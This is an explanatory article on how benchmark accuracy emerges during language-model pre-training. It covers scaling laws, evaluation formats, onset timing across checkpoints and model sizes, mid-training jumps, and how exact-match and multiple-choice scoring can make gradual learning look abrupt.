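# How Benchmark Performance Appears During Language-Model Pre-Training, and Why Its Timing Is Hard to Predict

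## Pre-training, benchmarks and the meaning of emergence

Pre-training is the long first phase of a language model's training, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. During pre-training, the average prediction error falls smoothly. But scores on many tests of knowledge, arithmetic or programming can stay at the level of guessing for much of the run, or across a wide range of model sizes, and then climb steeply. Researchers call such a late rise emergence. Its timing matters to a laboratory that must decide whether to extend a run whose scores are still flat, and to anyone forecasting when models will acquire a dangerous capability.

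### Next-token prediction and what it costs

A language model reads text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word. It uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A useful model has billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. Training starts with random parameter values. At each step, the training program feeds the model a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the actual next tokens, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. The program periodically saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint, which researchers can load and test as a separate model.

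The pre-training loss is the average error of the model's predictions. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. It is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 4.6 if it was one in a hundred, and zero only if it was one. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss.

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in a training run. For the usual architecture, it is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from the operations each parameter takes part in per token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four more when the program works out how to adjust the parameter. *ZGCM-1* (ZGCM Team, 2026) describes an open model with 7.39 billion parameters, whose general pre-training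 covered 0.99 trillion tokens in one stage and 3.20 trillion in the next. Its training compute for these two stages was therefore 6 × (7.39 × 10⁹) × (4.19 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.9 × 10²³ FLOPs. Each processor sustained about 585 trillion operations a second, so the run needed about 90,000 processor-hours.

### The loss law

Loss depends on N and D in a regular way. According to OpenAI's *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020), it falls as a power of model size, of dataset size and of compute, and some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. The form now standard comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

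L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of training, and E is the loss that even an ideal model would have, since text is never fully predictable. The term A/N^α is the penalty for having only N parameters, and B/D^β is the penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set the sizes of these penalties, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from the fit, and they hold for one kind of data and one training recipe.

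The constants published in 2022 were inaccurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding the exponents had increased the error. The refitted values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. With the unrounded constants, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens should finish at a loss of about 1.974. Of this, 1.817 is loss that no increase in model size or data can remove, 0.082 is due to limited size and 0.075 to limited data. Doubling the tokens would reduce the loss by 0.017.

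A formula of this kind lets a laboratory plan a large run in advance, which matters because, as Hoffmann and colleagues note, a very large model can typically be trained only once. The laboratory can train many small models, fit the constants, and choose the N and D that give the lowest predicted loss for the available compute. Hoffmann's team did this for the amount of compute used to train Gopher, a model of 280 billion parameters, and estimated that the best size was between 40 and 70 billion. They then trained Chinchilla, a model at the upper end of that range, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher on nearly every test with the same training compute.

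Finding the regularity requires trying many hyperparameter settings. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted the law to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. When they tried four settings of the learning rate and other hyperparameters at each size, no law was visible. The law was recognisable but imprecise with 64 settings, and accurate only with 256. The smooth trend therefore describes well-tuned runs, and small experiments with too little tuning can miss it.

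### How researchers score a base model

A base model has been pre-trained but has not had the post-training that teaches a model to follow instructions. It mostly just continues text, so testers usually put a few solved examples, often five, before each question so that the model can infer the task from them.

A testing program can score a multiple-choice question without having the model write anything. It computes the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a school question about the main material of the Earth's core, with four options: basalt, iron, magma and quartz. In the cloze format, the prompt contains only the question, and the program compares the probabilities of the four words. In the lettered format, the prompt also lists the options as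 A to D, and the program compares the probabilities of the four letters. This is closer to a human exam but requires the model to connect each label with its content. Long answers have low probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so many testers divide the log-probability by the answer's length in characters.

These choices can determine whether a model scores above chance. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-NeoX-20B on difficult science questions. The model scored 38.0% in the cloze format and 26.6% in the lettered one. With a margin of error of about 2.5 points, the lower score is indistinguishable from guessing. The choices can also change how models rank. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) scored six Norwegian models that differed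 only in their training text, and two defensible set-ups ranked them in largely opposite orders.

For free-form questions, the model writes its answer, and the program checks whether it matches the reference exactly. This check can reject a correct answer because of its format. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, points out that a program that looks for a phrase such as "The answer is:" will reject a correct number in the wrong place. For code, the program runs what the model wrote against a set of tests. That requires a protected environment, and *From Understanding to Generation* (2025), which looks for less demanding substitutes, used separate software to provide one. Testers often allow several attempts and report pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of k attempts passes. Gu and colleagues observe that free-form, mathematical and coding tasks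 tend to give less useful signals early in training and for small models, which is one reason testers mostly use multiple-choice questions for base models.

The chance level is the average score from random guessing. On a multiple-choice test with k options, it is 1/k, or 25% for four options. For free-form answers and code, it is practically zero because a random string is almost never the right answer or a working program. To compare tests with different chance levels, researchers often convert a score y into (y − b)/(1 − b), where b is the chance level, so 40% on a four-option test becomes 0.20. Six benchmarks appear often in research on training curves.

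| Benchmark | Content | Scoring | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam-style questions in 57 subjects, including mathematics, history and law | Four options | 25% |
| ARC | School science questions, in an Easy and a Challenge set | Nearly always four options | About 25% |
| HellaSwag | Short passages, each with a choice of continuations | Four options | 25% |
| BLiMP | Pairs of sentences, one grammatically acceptable and one not | The acceptable one must be more probable | 50% |
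| GSM8K | School arithmetic problems in words | Exact match on the final number | About 0 |
| HumanEval | Short programming tasks | Running tests | About 0 |

The onset of a capability is the first checkpoint or model size at which accuracy is reliably above chance. A score slightly above chance can be noise. On the 1,172 questions of the ARC Challenge set, a model that guesses every answer will score 25% on average, with a standard error of 1.3 points, so a single score of 27% is weak evidence that a model is doing better than guessing.

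Accuracy, exact match and pass rates are hard metrics, which score each answer as right or wrong. A soft metric, such as the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, varies continuously. The two can diverge during training. Qian and colleagues explain that even if a model's probability for the correct option rises steadily, its accuracy on that question doesn't improve until that option becomes more probable than all the others.

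### Emergence as Wei and colleagues defined it

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the term its most common meaning. It calls an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and adds that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. The evidence was a set of graphs plotting each model's accuracy against its training compute. On dozens of tasks, accuracy stayed near chance over several orders of magnitude of compute and then rose well above it. In GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model family, three-digit addition and subtraction emerged at 2.3 × 10²² FLOPs, in the 13-billion-parameter model. Above-chance accuracy on MMLU emerged at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, in the 175-billion-parameter model.

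Such thresholds vary between model families. On a related arithmetic test, GPT-3 needed about 2 × 10²² FLOPs, while Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³. Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower these thresholds.

The most instructive case is Word in Context, a test on the meanings of words in sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing in the one-shot version, where the prompt holds a single solved example. Its developers suspected the architecture or the training objective, and proposed a different design at a comparable size. But Google's PaLM, which kept the same general design, rose above chance once it reached 540 billion parameters and 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which showed that the limit had been scale rather than the method. The next smaller PaLM had used about a tenth of the compute, and with no model in between, the graphs could not show whether performance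 had risen suddenly or gradually.

Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) found in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, that this definition is the most widely used, but they saw no consensus. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) note in *Large Language Models and Emergence* that some authors apply the word to any ability a model acquires without explicit training for it. Krakauer and colleagues would reserve it for cases in which the network has reorganised internally, so that a simpler description of its workings predicts its behaviour. That stricter definition is reasonable, but Berti and colleagues observe that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue have not been tested against it. For questions of timing, a behavioural definition is enough: emergence is a late, steep rise in a capability that did not show in the scores of smaller models or earlier checkpoints.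 Critics can still object that some of the steepness comes from using hard metrics.

### Model scale and training time

"Smaller models or earlier checkpoints" covers two things that people often confuse: the scale at which a capability appears, and the point at which it appears within a single training run. Researchers can study the first by comparing finished models of different sizes, and the second by comparing checkpoints of the same model. Wei's graphs show differences in scale, so a 13-billion-parameter model that can add is one point on them, whether it learned to add in the first tenth of its training or the last.

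Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, measured emergence across both model size and training time in the same models. They used five sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. Each size had ten runs with different seeds, the numbers that fix a run's random choices. Their "point of emergence" is the first training step at which the correct token becomes the model's most probable prediction. On a simple repetition task, all ten runs succeeded at both 160 million and 410 million parameters, whereas some runs of smaller models never did. Larger models also succeeded earlier on average. Size and training time are therefore linked, and a model size that seems to lack a capability may only have needed more training.

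But training a model for longer cannot always substitute for making it larger. During a run D grows while N stays fixed, so the A/N^α term in the loss law never shrinks. With Besiroglu's constants, a one-billion-parameter model cannot get below a loss of about 2.17 however much text it is trained on, while the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example finishes at 1.97. If some capability required a loss of 2.0, the large model would acquire it late in its run, but the small model never would, and extending its run would waste money.

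Applying the law within a run also needs care because training recipes usually reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) towards the end. As Hoffmann and colleagues pointed out, a checkpoint from the middle of a long run therefore has a higher loss than the final checkpoint of a shorter run trained on the same number of tokens. The spacing of checkpoints also limits how precisely researchers can date an onset. Pythia's checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart for most of a run. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) followed small models on BLiMP through their first 2,000 steps, with checkpoints 100 steps apart.

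A team about to train a model with 10²³ FLOPs can forecast its final loss fairly well, but often cannot predict at which checkpoint the model will begin to add three-digit numbers, or whether it ever will. This is partly because loss is an average over all tokens, and a given skill may matter for very few of them. If a skill affects one token in 100,000, and learning it raises the model's probability for the right token in those places from 1% to 90%, the average loss falls by 0.000045. Doubling Chinchilla's training data would lower the loss several hundred times as much. A model can therefore gain a capability without a visible change in its loss curve. Researchers have tried to convert predicted loss into predicted accuracy, with mixed results. In a 2025 count that Lourie and colleagues cite from their earlier work, as few as 39% of benchmark tasks scaled reliably.

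## What accuracy curves look like over a training run and across model sizes

The developers of ZGCM-1, an open model released in September 2026, tested 54 checkpoints between 40 billion and 4.19 trillion training tokens, using the same prompts and settings throughout. The scores below come from *ZGCM-1*, and each is an average over five neighbouring checkpoints. The last column gives the share of the total gain achieved by about 1 trillion tokens.

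| Test | Chance level | 0.04–0.07T tokens | Near 1.0T | Near 2.5T | 3.67–4.18T | Share of gain by 1.0T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 50% | 50.7% | 66.0% | 66.1% | 69.0% | 84% |
| CommonsenseQA | 20% | 19.0% | 57.7% | 64.3% | 67.9% | 79% |
| OpenBookQA | 25% | 24.8% | 60.8% | 72.4% | 78.8% | 67% |
| MMLU | 25% | 26.4% | 48.3% | 56.9% | 59.5% | 66% |
| ARC Challenge | 25% | 25.0% | 56.1% | 69.7% | 75.9% | 61% |
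| GSM8K | About 0 | 11.5% | 38.6% | 57.1% | 59.1% | 57% |
| HellaSwag | 25% | 24.6% | 42.8% | 52.7% | 57.2% | 56% |
| PIQA | 50% | 53.8% | 64.8% | 69.8% | 74.9% | 52% |
| HumanEval | About 0 | 13.7% | 28.3% | 36.5% | 43.5% | 49% |
| Minerva Math | About 0 | 6.8% | 20.4% | 32.8% | 38.4% | 43% |
| GSM-Symbolic | About 0 | 1.2% | 25.6% | 49.2% | 64.0% | 39% |

WinoGrande tests whether a model can identify which noun a pronoun refers to. CommonsenseQA covers everyday common sense, PIQA covers physical common sense, and OpenBookQA covers elementary science. Minerva Math consists of harder mathematics problems, and GSM-Symbolic consists of GSM8K problems with the names and numbers changed.

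After 40 to 70 billion tokens, the model was not clearly better than guessing on any of the seven multiple-choice tests. Its 26.4% on MMLU came from 1,425 questions, so the standard error is about 1.1 points. By 1 trillion tokens, it was far above chance on all seven. Its accuracy on each test therefore rose clearly above chance somewhere between the first two windows, but the averages are too coarse to narrow the timing further.

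The model already solved 11.5% of the problems in GSM8K and 13.7% of the tasks in HumanEval, both free-form tests, while its MMLU score was still flat. Usually, multiple-choice scores improve first. The order was probably reversed here because the developers had each checkpoint write out its answer, and a model early in training may be able to produce a number before it can reliably match a lettered option to its content.

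MMLU curves all start near 25%, because an untrained model can only guess. One example is the curve for EngGPT2, an Italian model trained on 2.5 trillion tokens (Ciarfaglia, Cipolla and colleagues, 2026). Comparing its curve with ZGCM-1's by token count would be misleading, because the two models used different amounts of compute per token. EngGPT2 has 16 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion of them for any one token, and its pre-training took 5.5 × 10²² FLOPs. ZGCM-1 had used about twice that when it reached 2.5 trillion tokens.

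Compute also gives a fairer comparison with older models. At 1 trillion tokens, ZGCM-1 had used about 4.4 × 10²² FLOPs and scored 48% on MMLU. In the graphs of Wei and colleagues, GPT-3 needed seven times as much compute to rise above chance.

The training text also changed during the run. For the first 0.99 trillion tokens, the developers ordered general text by difficulty, from simple vocabulary to complex, and mixed in code and mathematics separately. They then dropped the ordering, raised the share of code and mathematics, and added specialised reasoning material. Between the second and third windows, GSM8K rose by 18 points and MMLU by 9, and some of that difference may come from the new mixture. In a trial of 10 billion tokens, ordering the text by difficulty raised the model's loss on MMLU text from 1.03 to 1.12 bits per byte (lower is better). A different order of the same text could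 well have moved some of these onsets.

### Early and late onsets in one model

OLMo 2, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, may have the widest gap between onsets measured in a single open run. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested its checkpoints on grammar and false beliefs. The grammar test used a tenth of BLiMP, with 100 sentence pairs for each of 67 phenomena. The false-belief test has 192 short stories in which one character puts an object somewhere and another moves it. The model completes a sentence about where the first character will look, or thinks the object is, and the researchers compare the probabilities of the two places.

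The 7-billion-parameter model passed 80% on BLiMP within 25 billion tokens and stayed there. Its overall score on the belief stories took at least 300 billion tokens to settle above chance. Both tests offer two choices and use the same kind of probability comparison, so the scoring rule cannot explain a gap of this size. Much of the gap probably arises because the grammatical patterns that BLiMP tests occur in nearly every sentence of the training text, while stories about mistaken beliefs are rare.

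Accuracy rose even later in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) looked for a task that was hard for this model and chose logical deduction, which requires working out the order of several objects from a list of clues. The model scored 0% up to step 10,000 (about 21 billion tokens), 24% at step 50,000 (about 105 billion) and 50% at the end of training, step 143,000 (about 300 billion). Billa also found changes in the model's internal representations well before the rise.

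Logical-deduction questions in BIG-Bench Hard, the collection that Billa used, have three, five or seven options. A model that had learned only to name one of the options would score between 14% and 33%. The climb from 0% to the middle score of 24% may therefore show the model learning what an answer looks like, and only the later climb to 50% is good evidence of deduction. If so, the skill appeared after step 50,000, in the last two thirds of the run.

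### The same rise across model sizes

Delphi is a scaling ladder, a set of models trained by one recipe at increasing compute budgets. Its largest model has 25 billion parameters and was trained on 600 billion tokens, according to Marin's model card *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) tested Delphi models at twelve budgets, from 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOPs, on the first 256 GSM8K test problems. They sampled each problem 64 times per model and averaged over three seeds at every budget except the largest, so their scores are unusually precise.

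| Training compute | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁸ up to, but not including, 10²² FLOPs | 0.5–2% for every model |
| 10²² FLOPs | The end of the flat stretch |
| 10²³ FLOPs | 25.9% |

Accuracy barely changes between the bottom of the ladder and 10²¹ FLOPs, even though compute grows more than three-hundredfold, and it stays flat until 10²² FLOPs. The next model has ten times as much compute, so the rise happened somewhere within that factor of ten, but its shape is unknown. Wei's graphs had the same gap for PaLM. The 10²² models also gave little warning of the rise. When van Adrichem's team added them to a standard extrapolation, its forecast for the largest model was still 12 points too low, compared with 13 without them.

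GSM8K ability does not always begin at 10²² FLOPs. ZGCM-1 scored 11.5% in its earliest window, after only about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs. At 2.5 trillion tokens, its compute was 1.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, close to that of the largest Delphi model, but its score was 57%, more than double that model's. Differences in evaluation account for an unknown part of the gap, since van Adrichem's team accepted an answer only if it followed a set marker, and ZGCM-1's developers used at most 200 problems. Data is the more plausible main cause, because ZGCM-1 trained on a great deal of mathematics. The Delphi curve is a clean measurement within one recipe, but it is much weaker evidence about other recipes.

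### Comparing sizes at equal tokens and at equal loss

Researchers can compare a small and a large model partway through training by evaluating both after the same number of tokens. They can also compare them at the same loss, which the large model reaches in fewer tokens.

Billa provides the cleanest comparison of model sizes at equal amounts of data. Billa trained six small models, from 405,000 to 151 million parameters, on eight symbolic tasks at once. All six used the same batch size, so at any given step they had trained on the same amount of data. The table shows the step at which accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints.

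| Task | 405K | 1.8M | 7.4M | 25.2M | 85M | 151M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy five digits | 700 | 700 | 400 | 600 | 500 | 400 |
| Sort five numbers | 1,100 | 900 | 900 | 700 | 900 | 500 |
| Add two-digit numbers | 5,700 | 3,100 | 3,900 | 3,200 | 3,500 | 2,600 |
| Find a remainder | 6,500 | 5,100 | 5,000 | 3,600 | 3,600 | 3,500 |
| Multiply one digit by two | 6,900 | 5,400 | 4,700 | 4,100 | 3,500 | 3,400 |

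Larger models usually learned a task earlier, but the effect was modest. A model with 370 times as many parameters learned the easier multiplication task in half as many steps. The task mattered far more than model size. The four middle-sized models needed between 43,000 and 56,000 steps to learn to multiply two two-digit numbers, about ten times as many as for the easier task, and the smallest model did not learn it within 100,000 steps. The three largest models had a peak learning rate one third that of the others, which puts them at a slight disadvantage in this comparison.

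The table omits two of Billa's other tasks, parity and comparing two numbers, because reaching the 50% threshold on them does not show that a model has learned anything. Parity has two possible answers, and "less" is correct for almost half of the number comparisons, so a model that always gives the same answer scores about 50% on either task. Billa's dates for these tasks vary irregularly from one model size to the next, as expected when scores stay close to the threshold.

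*Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia et al., 2022), the classic study of models at equal loss, compared checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. When two models of different sizes had the same perplexity, their predictions were improving on much the same subset of tokens. Perplexity also predicted accuracy on 74 multiple-choice tasks, regardless of model size. These results suggest that a larger model mostly follows the same path as a smaller one, but faster and further. Early in training, every model learned to give higher probability to sentences that were grammatical but false or nonsensical. Only the larger ones went further and learned to make such sentences less probable again.

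Pythia's logical-deduction scores partly fit this pattern. With Besiroglu's constants, the loss law gives a loss of about 2.44 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model at the end of its run, and about 2.42 for the 2.8-billion-parameter model at step 10,000, 7% of the way through its run. These estimates are rough because the constants come from other data and assume a finished learning-rate schedule. The accuracies at those points are also fairly close, at 4% for the small model and 0% for the large one. But the small model had scored 28% at step 100,000, when its loss was slightly higher than at the end, and loss does not explain why its accuracy then fell to 4%.

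The rule is also less reliable when the training recipe changes. By the same constants, the largest Delphi model and ZGCM-1 at 2.5 trillion tokens should have nearly equal losses, 2.04 and 2.06, because one has more parameters and the other more data, but their GSM8K scores differ by 31 points. Xia's result came from models trained on the same data, and loss on general text is a poor indicator of how much of that text was arithmetic.

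### Erratic curves and declines

BLiMP in OLMo 2 shows the simplest shape, an early rise that soon levels off. Logical deduction in the larger Pythia shows a long plateau followed by a rise. Many published curves are much messier, partly because the tests are small. ZGCM-1's developers used only 50 questions each for OpenBookQA, Minerva Math and GSM-Symbolic, so each question is worth two percentage points, and a score near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. *ZGCM-1* therefore treats only the overall trend on these tests as informative. WinoGrande accuracy stood at 66% from 1 to 2.5 trillion tokens and then rose 3 points, but even this apparent stall could be noise, since the test had at most 200 questions.

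A model's actual behaviour can also change erratically during training. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested every available checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 and found that scores varied considerably from one to the next. They used the same stories each time, so any change in score came from a change in the model's answers.

More surprisingly, as training went on, performance got worse on the half of the stories in which the character misses the move and has a false belief. In the other half, the character sees the move and has a true belief. The final scores for four model sizes, each based on 48 stories, help to explain this decline.

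| Model size | False belief, "goes to" | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, "goes to" | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7B | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13B | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32B | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

The column headings refer to the last sentence of the story, which says either that the character "goes to" get the object from somewhere or that the character "thinks" it is somewhere. With "goes to", the 7-billion-parameter model nearly always named the object's actual location, which is right in every true-belief story and wrong in every false-belief one. With "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model usually named the original location, whether or not the character had seen the move. Only the largest model did well on both kinds of story, and only with "goes to".

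The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 57% over all four columns, which is above the 50% expected from guessing and would count as an onset. But it scored 30% on the false-belief half, well below chance. An average can therefore rise above chance while the model still lacks the ability the test is named after.

Accuracy in the "thinks" column for true beliefs also falls as models get larger, from 75% at 1 billion parameters to 19% at 13 billion, then partly recovers at 32 billion. Kouwenhoven's team suggest that people mostly write "Alex thinks" when Alex may be mistaken, and that larger models learn this association more strongly. They tested this on the instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model by computing the average difference between its internal states for "thinks" and "goes to" versions of the stories. Subtracting that difference while the model read a true-belief story made it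 more accurate. This is good evidence that the wording drives the answers in that model, but it doesn't show when in pre-training the association formed.

The smaller Pythia's fall from 28% to 4% on logical deduction is harder to interpret. Both scores are no higher than a model could get by choosing options at random, so the model may have stopped answering in the expected form without losing any ability to reason. Billa thinks the task is at the limit of what a model this size can do. Under either interpretation, a test at step 100,000 alone would have suggested that the model was gaining a capability, but this apparent capability was gone 43,000 steps later.

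### The jump near the end of a run

Many developers now finish pre-training with a separate stage, often called mid-training. Benchmark scores can rise more in a few hundred billion tokens of this stage than in the preceding trillion.

Near the end of training, developers lower the learning rate and change the data. While the rate is high, each adjustment overshoots a little, and the parameters keep moving around a good setting without settling in it. When the rate is lowered, the parameters settle and the loss drops quickly. Some of this improvement is progress the model had already made but that the large adjustments were hiding. Developers also save their best material for this stage and increase the share of mathematics, code, worked solutions and instructions, much of which resembles benchmark questions.

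ZGCM-1's developers held the main learning rate constant, at 2 × 10⁻⁴, throughout general pre-training, so the slowing of its MMLU curve after 2.5 trillion tokens came before any learning-rate decay. They then halved the rate and trained on another 600 billion tokens, 14% of what the model had already seen. The new mixture was about 20% code and about 20% mathematics, and also contained instructions, reasoning examples and records of software agents at work. At several points they briefly fine-tuned a copy of the model on a fixed set of examples and then tested the copy.

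| Test, after brief fine-tuning | End of general pre-training | End of mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 35.8% | 74.1% |
| HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more checks) | 43.3% | 73.8% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 29.6% | 72.6% |
| MMLU | 44.2% | 72.6% |

These gains are very large, but the MMLU figure overstates the effect of mid-training. When the developers tested the model directly at the end of general pre-training, it scored 59.5% on MMLU. The fine-tuned copy scored 15 points lower, so the fine-tuning or the different way of testing lowered its score. Measured from 59.5%, the gain is about 13 points instead of 28. The last copy also had three passes through the fine-tuning examples, while the earlier ones had two. *ZGCM-1* acknowledges this as a reason not to treat the comparison as controlled. Even the smaller gain is much larger than the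 2.6 points added by the last 1.7 trillion tokens of general pre-training.

The learning rate fell at the same time as the data changed, so it is impossible to tell from this run how much each contributed to the jump. The pattern of gains suggests that the data contributed more. Instruction following rose by 43 points just after the developers had added instructions to the mixture, and smaller adjustments alone seem unlikely to have caused that. OLMo 2 also had a mid-training stage with specialised material, but Kouwenhoven's team saw no clear difference in its belief-story scores between the start and end of that stage. If a lower learning rate revealed every kind of hidden ability, those scores should have improved too.

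Such changes can also happen earlier in training. Marin, an open project, started training an 8-billion-parameter model before settling on a recipe, and its developers changed the data and training techniques along the way. A bend in such a run's accuracy curve may come from a change in the data mixture, so dating an onset from the curve requires the training log as well as the scores.

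## How scoring rules can turn gradual learning into a late jump

A model's accuracy can stay flat and then climb steeply while the model improves steadily, even if the data and learning rate never change during the run. The scoring rule can cause this, as can the format of the questions, the mix of easy and hard ones, or a test too small to register weak scores.

### Exact match and long answers

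Suppose an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer is right with probability p^L.

| Chance that each token is right | 5-token answer right | 20-token answer right | Expected wrong tokens in 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.0001% | 10 |
| 80% | 33% | 1% | 4 |
| 90% | 59% | 12% | 2 |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 1 |
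| 99% | 95% | 82% | 0.2 |

On a test with 20-token answers, accuracy stays at or below about 1% while p, the probability of getting each token right, rises from 50% to 80%. Accuracy then climbs to 82% as p reaches 99%. The number of wrong tokens, a soft metric, falls at the same rate throughout. The effect is just as strong when the loss follows a power law, so that each halving of the loss requires multiplying compute by the same factor. If the loss starts at 0.89 per answer token, accuracy rises from practically zero to 0.01%, 1%, 11%, 33% and 57% over five successive halvings.

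Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) used this arithmetic to explain emergence across model sizes in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that many published jumps come mainly from the researcher's choice of metric, and to a lesser extent from test sets too small to detect the weak performance of small models and from plotting too few large models. They did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

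They first tested GPT-3 models of four sizes on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they required the whole number to be right, accuracy on answers of four or five digits stayed low and then rose sharply as model size increased. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to correct the answer, the improvement looked gradual. With more test problems, even the smallest model scored above chance. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as p^L implies.

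Berti and colleagues raise fair objections. The graph on which accuracy itself looks smooth has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. Edit distance is also a poor measure of arithmetic, since 2724 is one edit away from 9724 but wrong by 7,000. The largest of the four models was also 26 times the size of the next largest, which leaves a wide gap, as in Wei's graphs.

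Ganguli and colleagues (2022), quoted by Berti and colleagues, report accuracy on three-digit addition of 1% with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If answers have three digits and errors are independent, per-digit accuracy is the cube root of whole-answer accuracy, or 22%, 43% and 93%. Whole-answer accuracy rose by about 6 percentage points per doubling of model size between the two smaller models and 19 between the two larger ones, while the gain in per-digit accuracy fell from about 19 points per doubling to 13. By this rough estimate, the scoring rule can account for all of the acceleration in this case.

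Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo acknowledge that token errors are not independent, and this can greatly change the curve. If p is 0.99 on half the problems and 0.61 on the other half, the average is still 0.80, but the model gets 41% of 20-token answers right instead of 1%. On a test of mixed difficulty, accuracy therefore rises earlier and less steeply than the formula predicts.

Schaeffer's team next examined BIG-Bench, which has more than 200 tasks and 39 preferred metrics. Only four of these metrics appeared in a hand-labelled list of emergent abilities, and exact match and right-or-wrong multiple choice accounted for over 92% of the cases. That share is informative because BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, not just with those two metrics. When the team rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with a soft metric, the jumps disappeared, although Berti and colleagues point out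 that this test covered only three tasks. They also object to the cut-off in a related analysis, which divided the full range of each curve by its median step and required a result above 100 to count as emergence. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, so their jump would not count.

The vision experiments are more convincing because the team produced jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild images, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the images whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the score jumped. Networks that classified handwritten characters also improved gradually on single images, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when they had to get several right at once. These results show that a scoring rule can create a jump by itself, but whether it created a particular jump in a language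 model has to be checked task by task.

### From log-probability to a multiple-choice score

In a multiple-choice test the model has no long answer to complete, so p^L cannot explain a late rise in the score. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) traces how the log-probability of the right answer becomes the final score. The testing program converts the log-probability into a probability, divides it by the total probability of all the options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share.

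| Step | Earlier checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the right option | −2.81 | −2.12 |
| Probability of the right option | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.05, 0.03, 0.02 | 0.15, 0.04, 0.03 |
| Right option's share of the total | 37.5% | 35.3% |
| Score | Right | Wrong |

The model has doubled its probability for the right answer and lost the mark, because one wrong option gained even more.

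Schaeffer's team tested how the choice of metric affects the correlation between a model's score on each question and its training compute, using five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, the correlation exceeded 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the log-probability of the right answer. Converting log-probabilities into probabilities did not change this figure, because the team used a correlation that depends only on rank order. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the options cut the figure to about 40%, and marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further. Ranking the metrics by their correlation with compute gave the same order in at least 82% of the comparisons across benchmarks, model families and statistics.

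Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it divides probability among the wrong options. On a four-option question, a share above 50% for the correct option guarantees a right answer, and a share below 25% guarantees a wrong one. In between, a share of 40% is enough if the other options have 20% each, but not if one of them has the remaining 60%. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove this dependence, because moving probability from one wrong option to another can change whether an answer is marked correct, and these changes need not cancel out.

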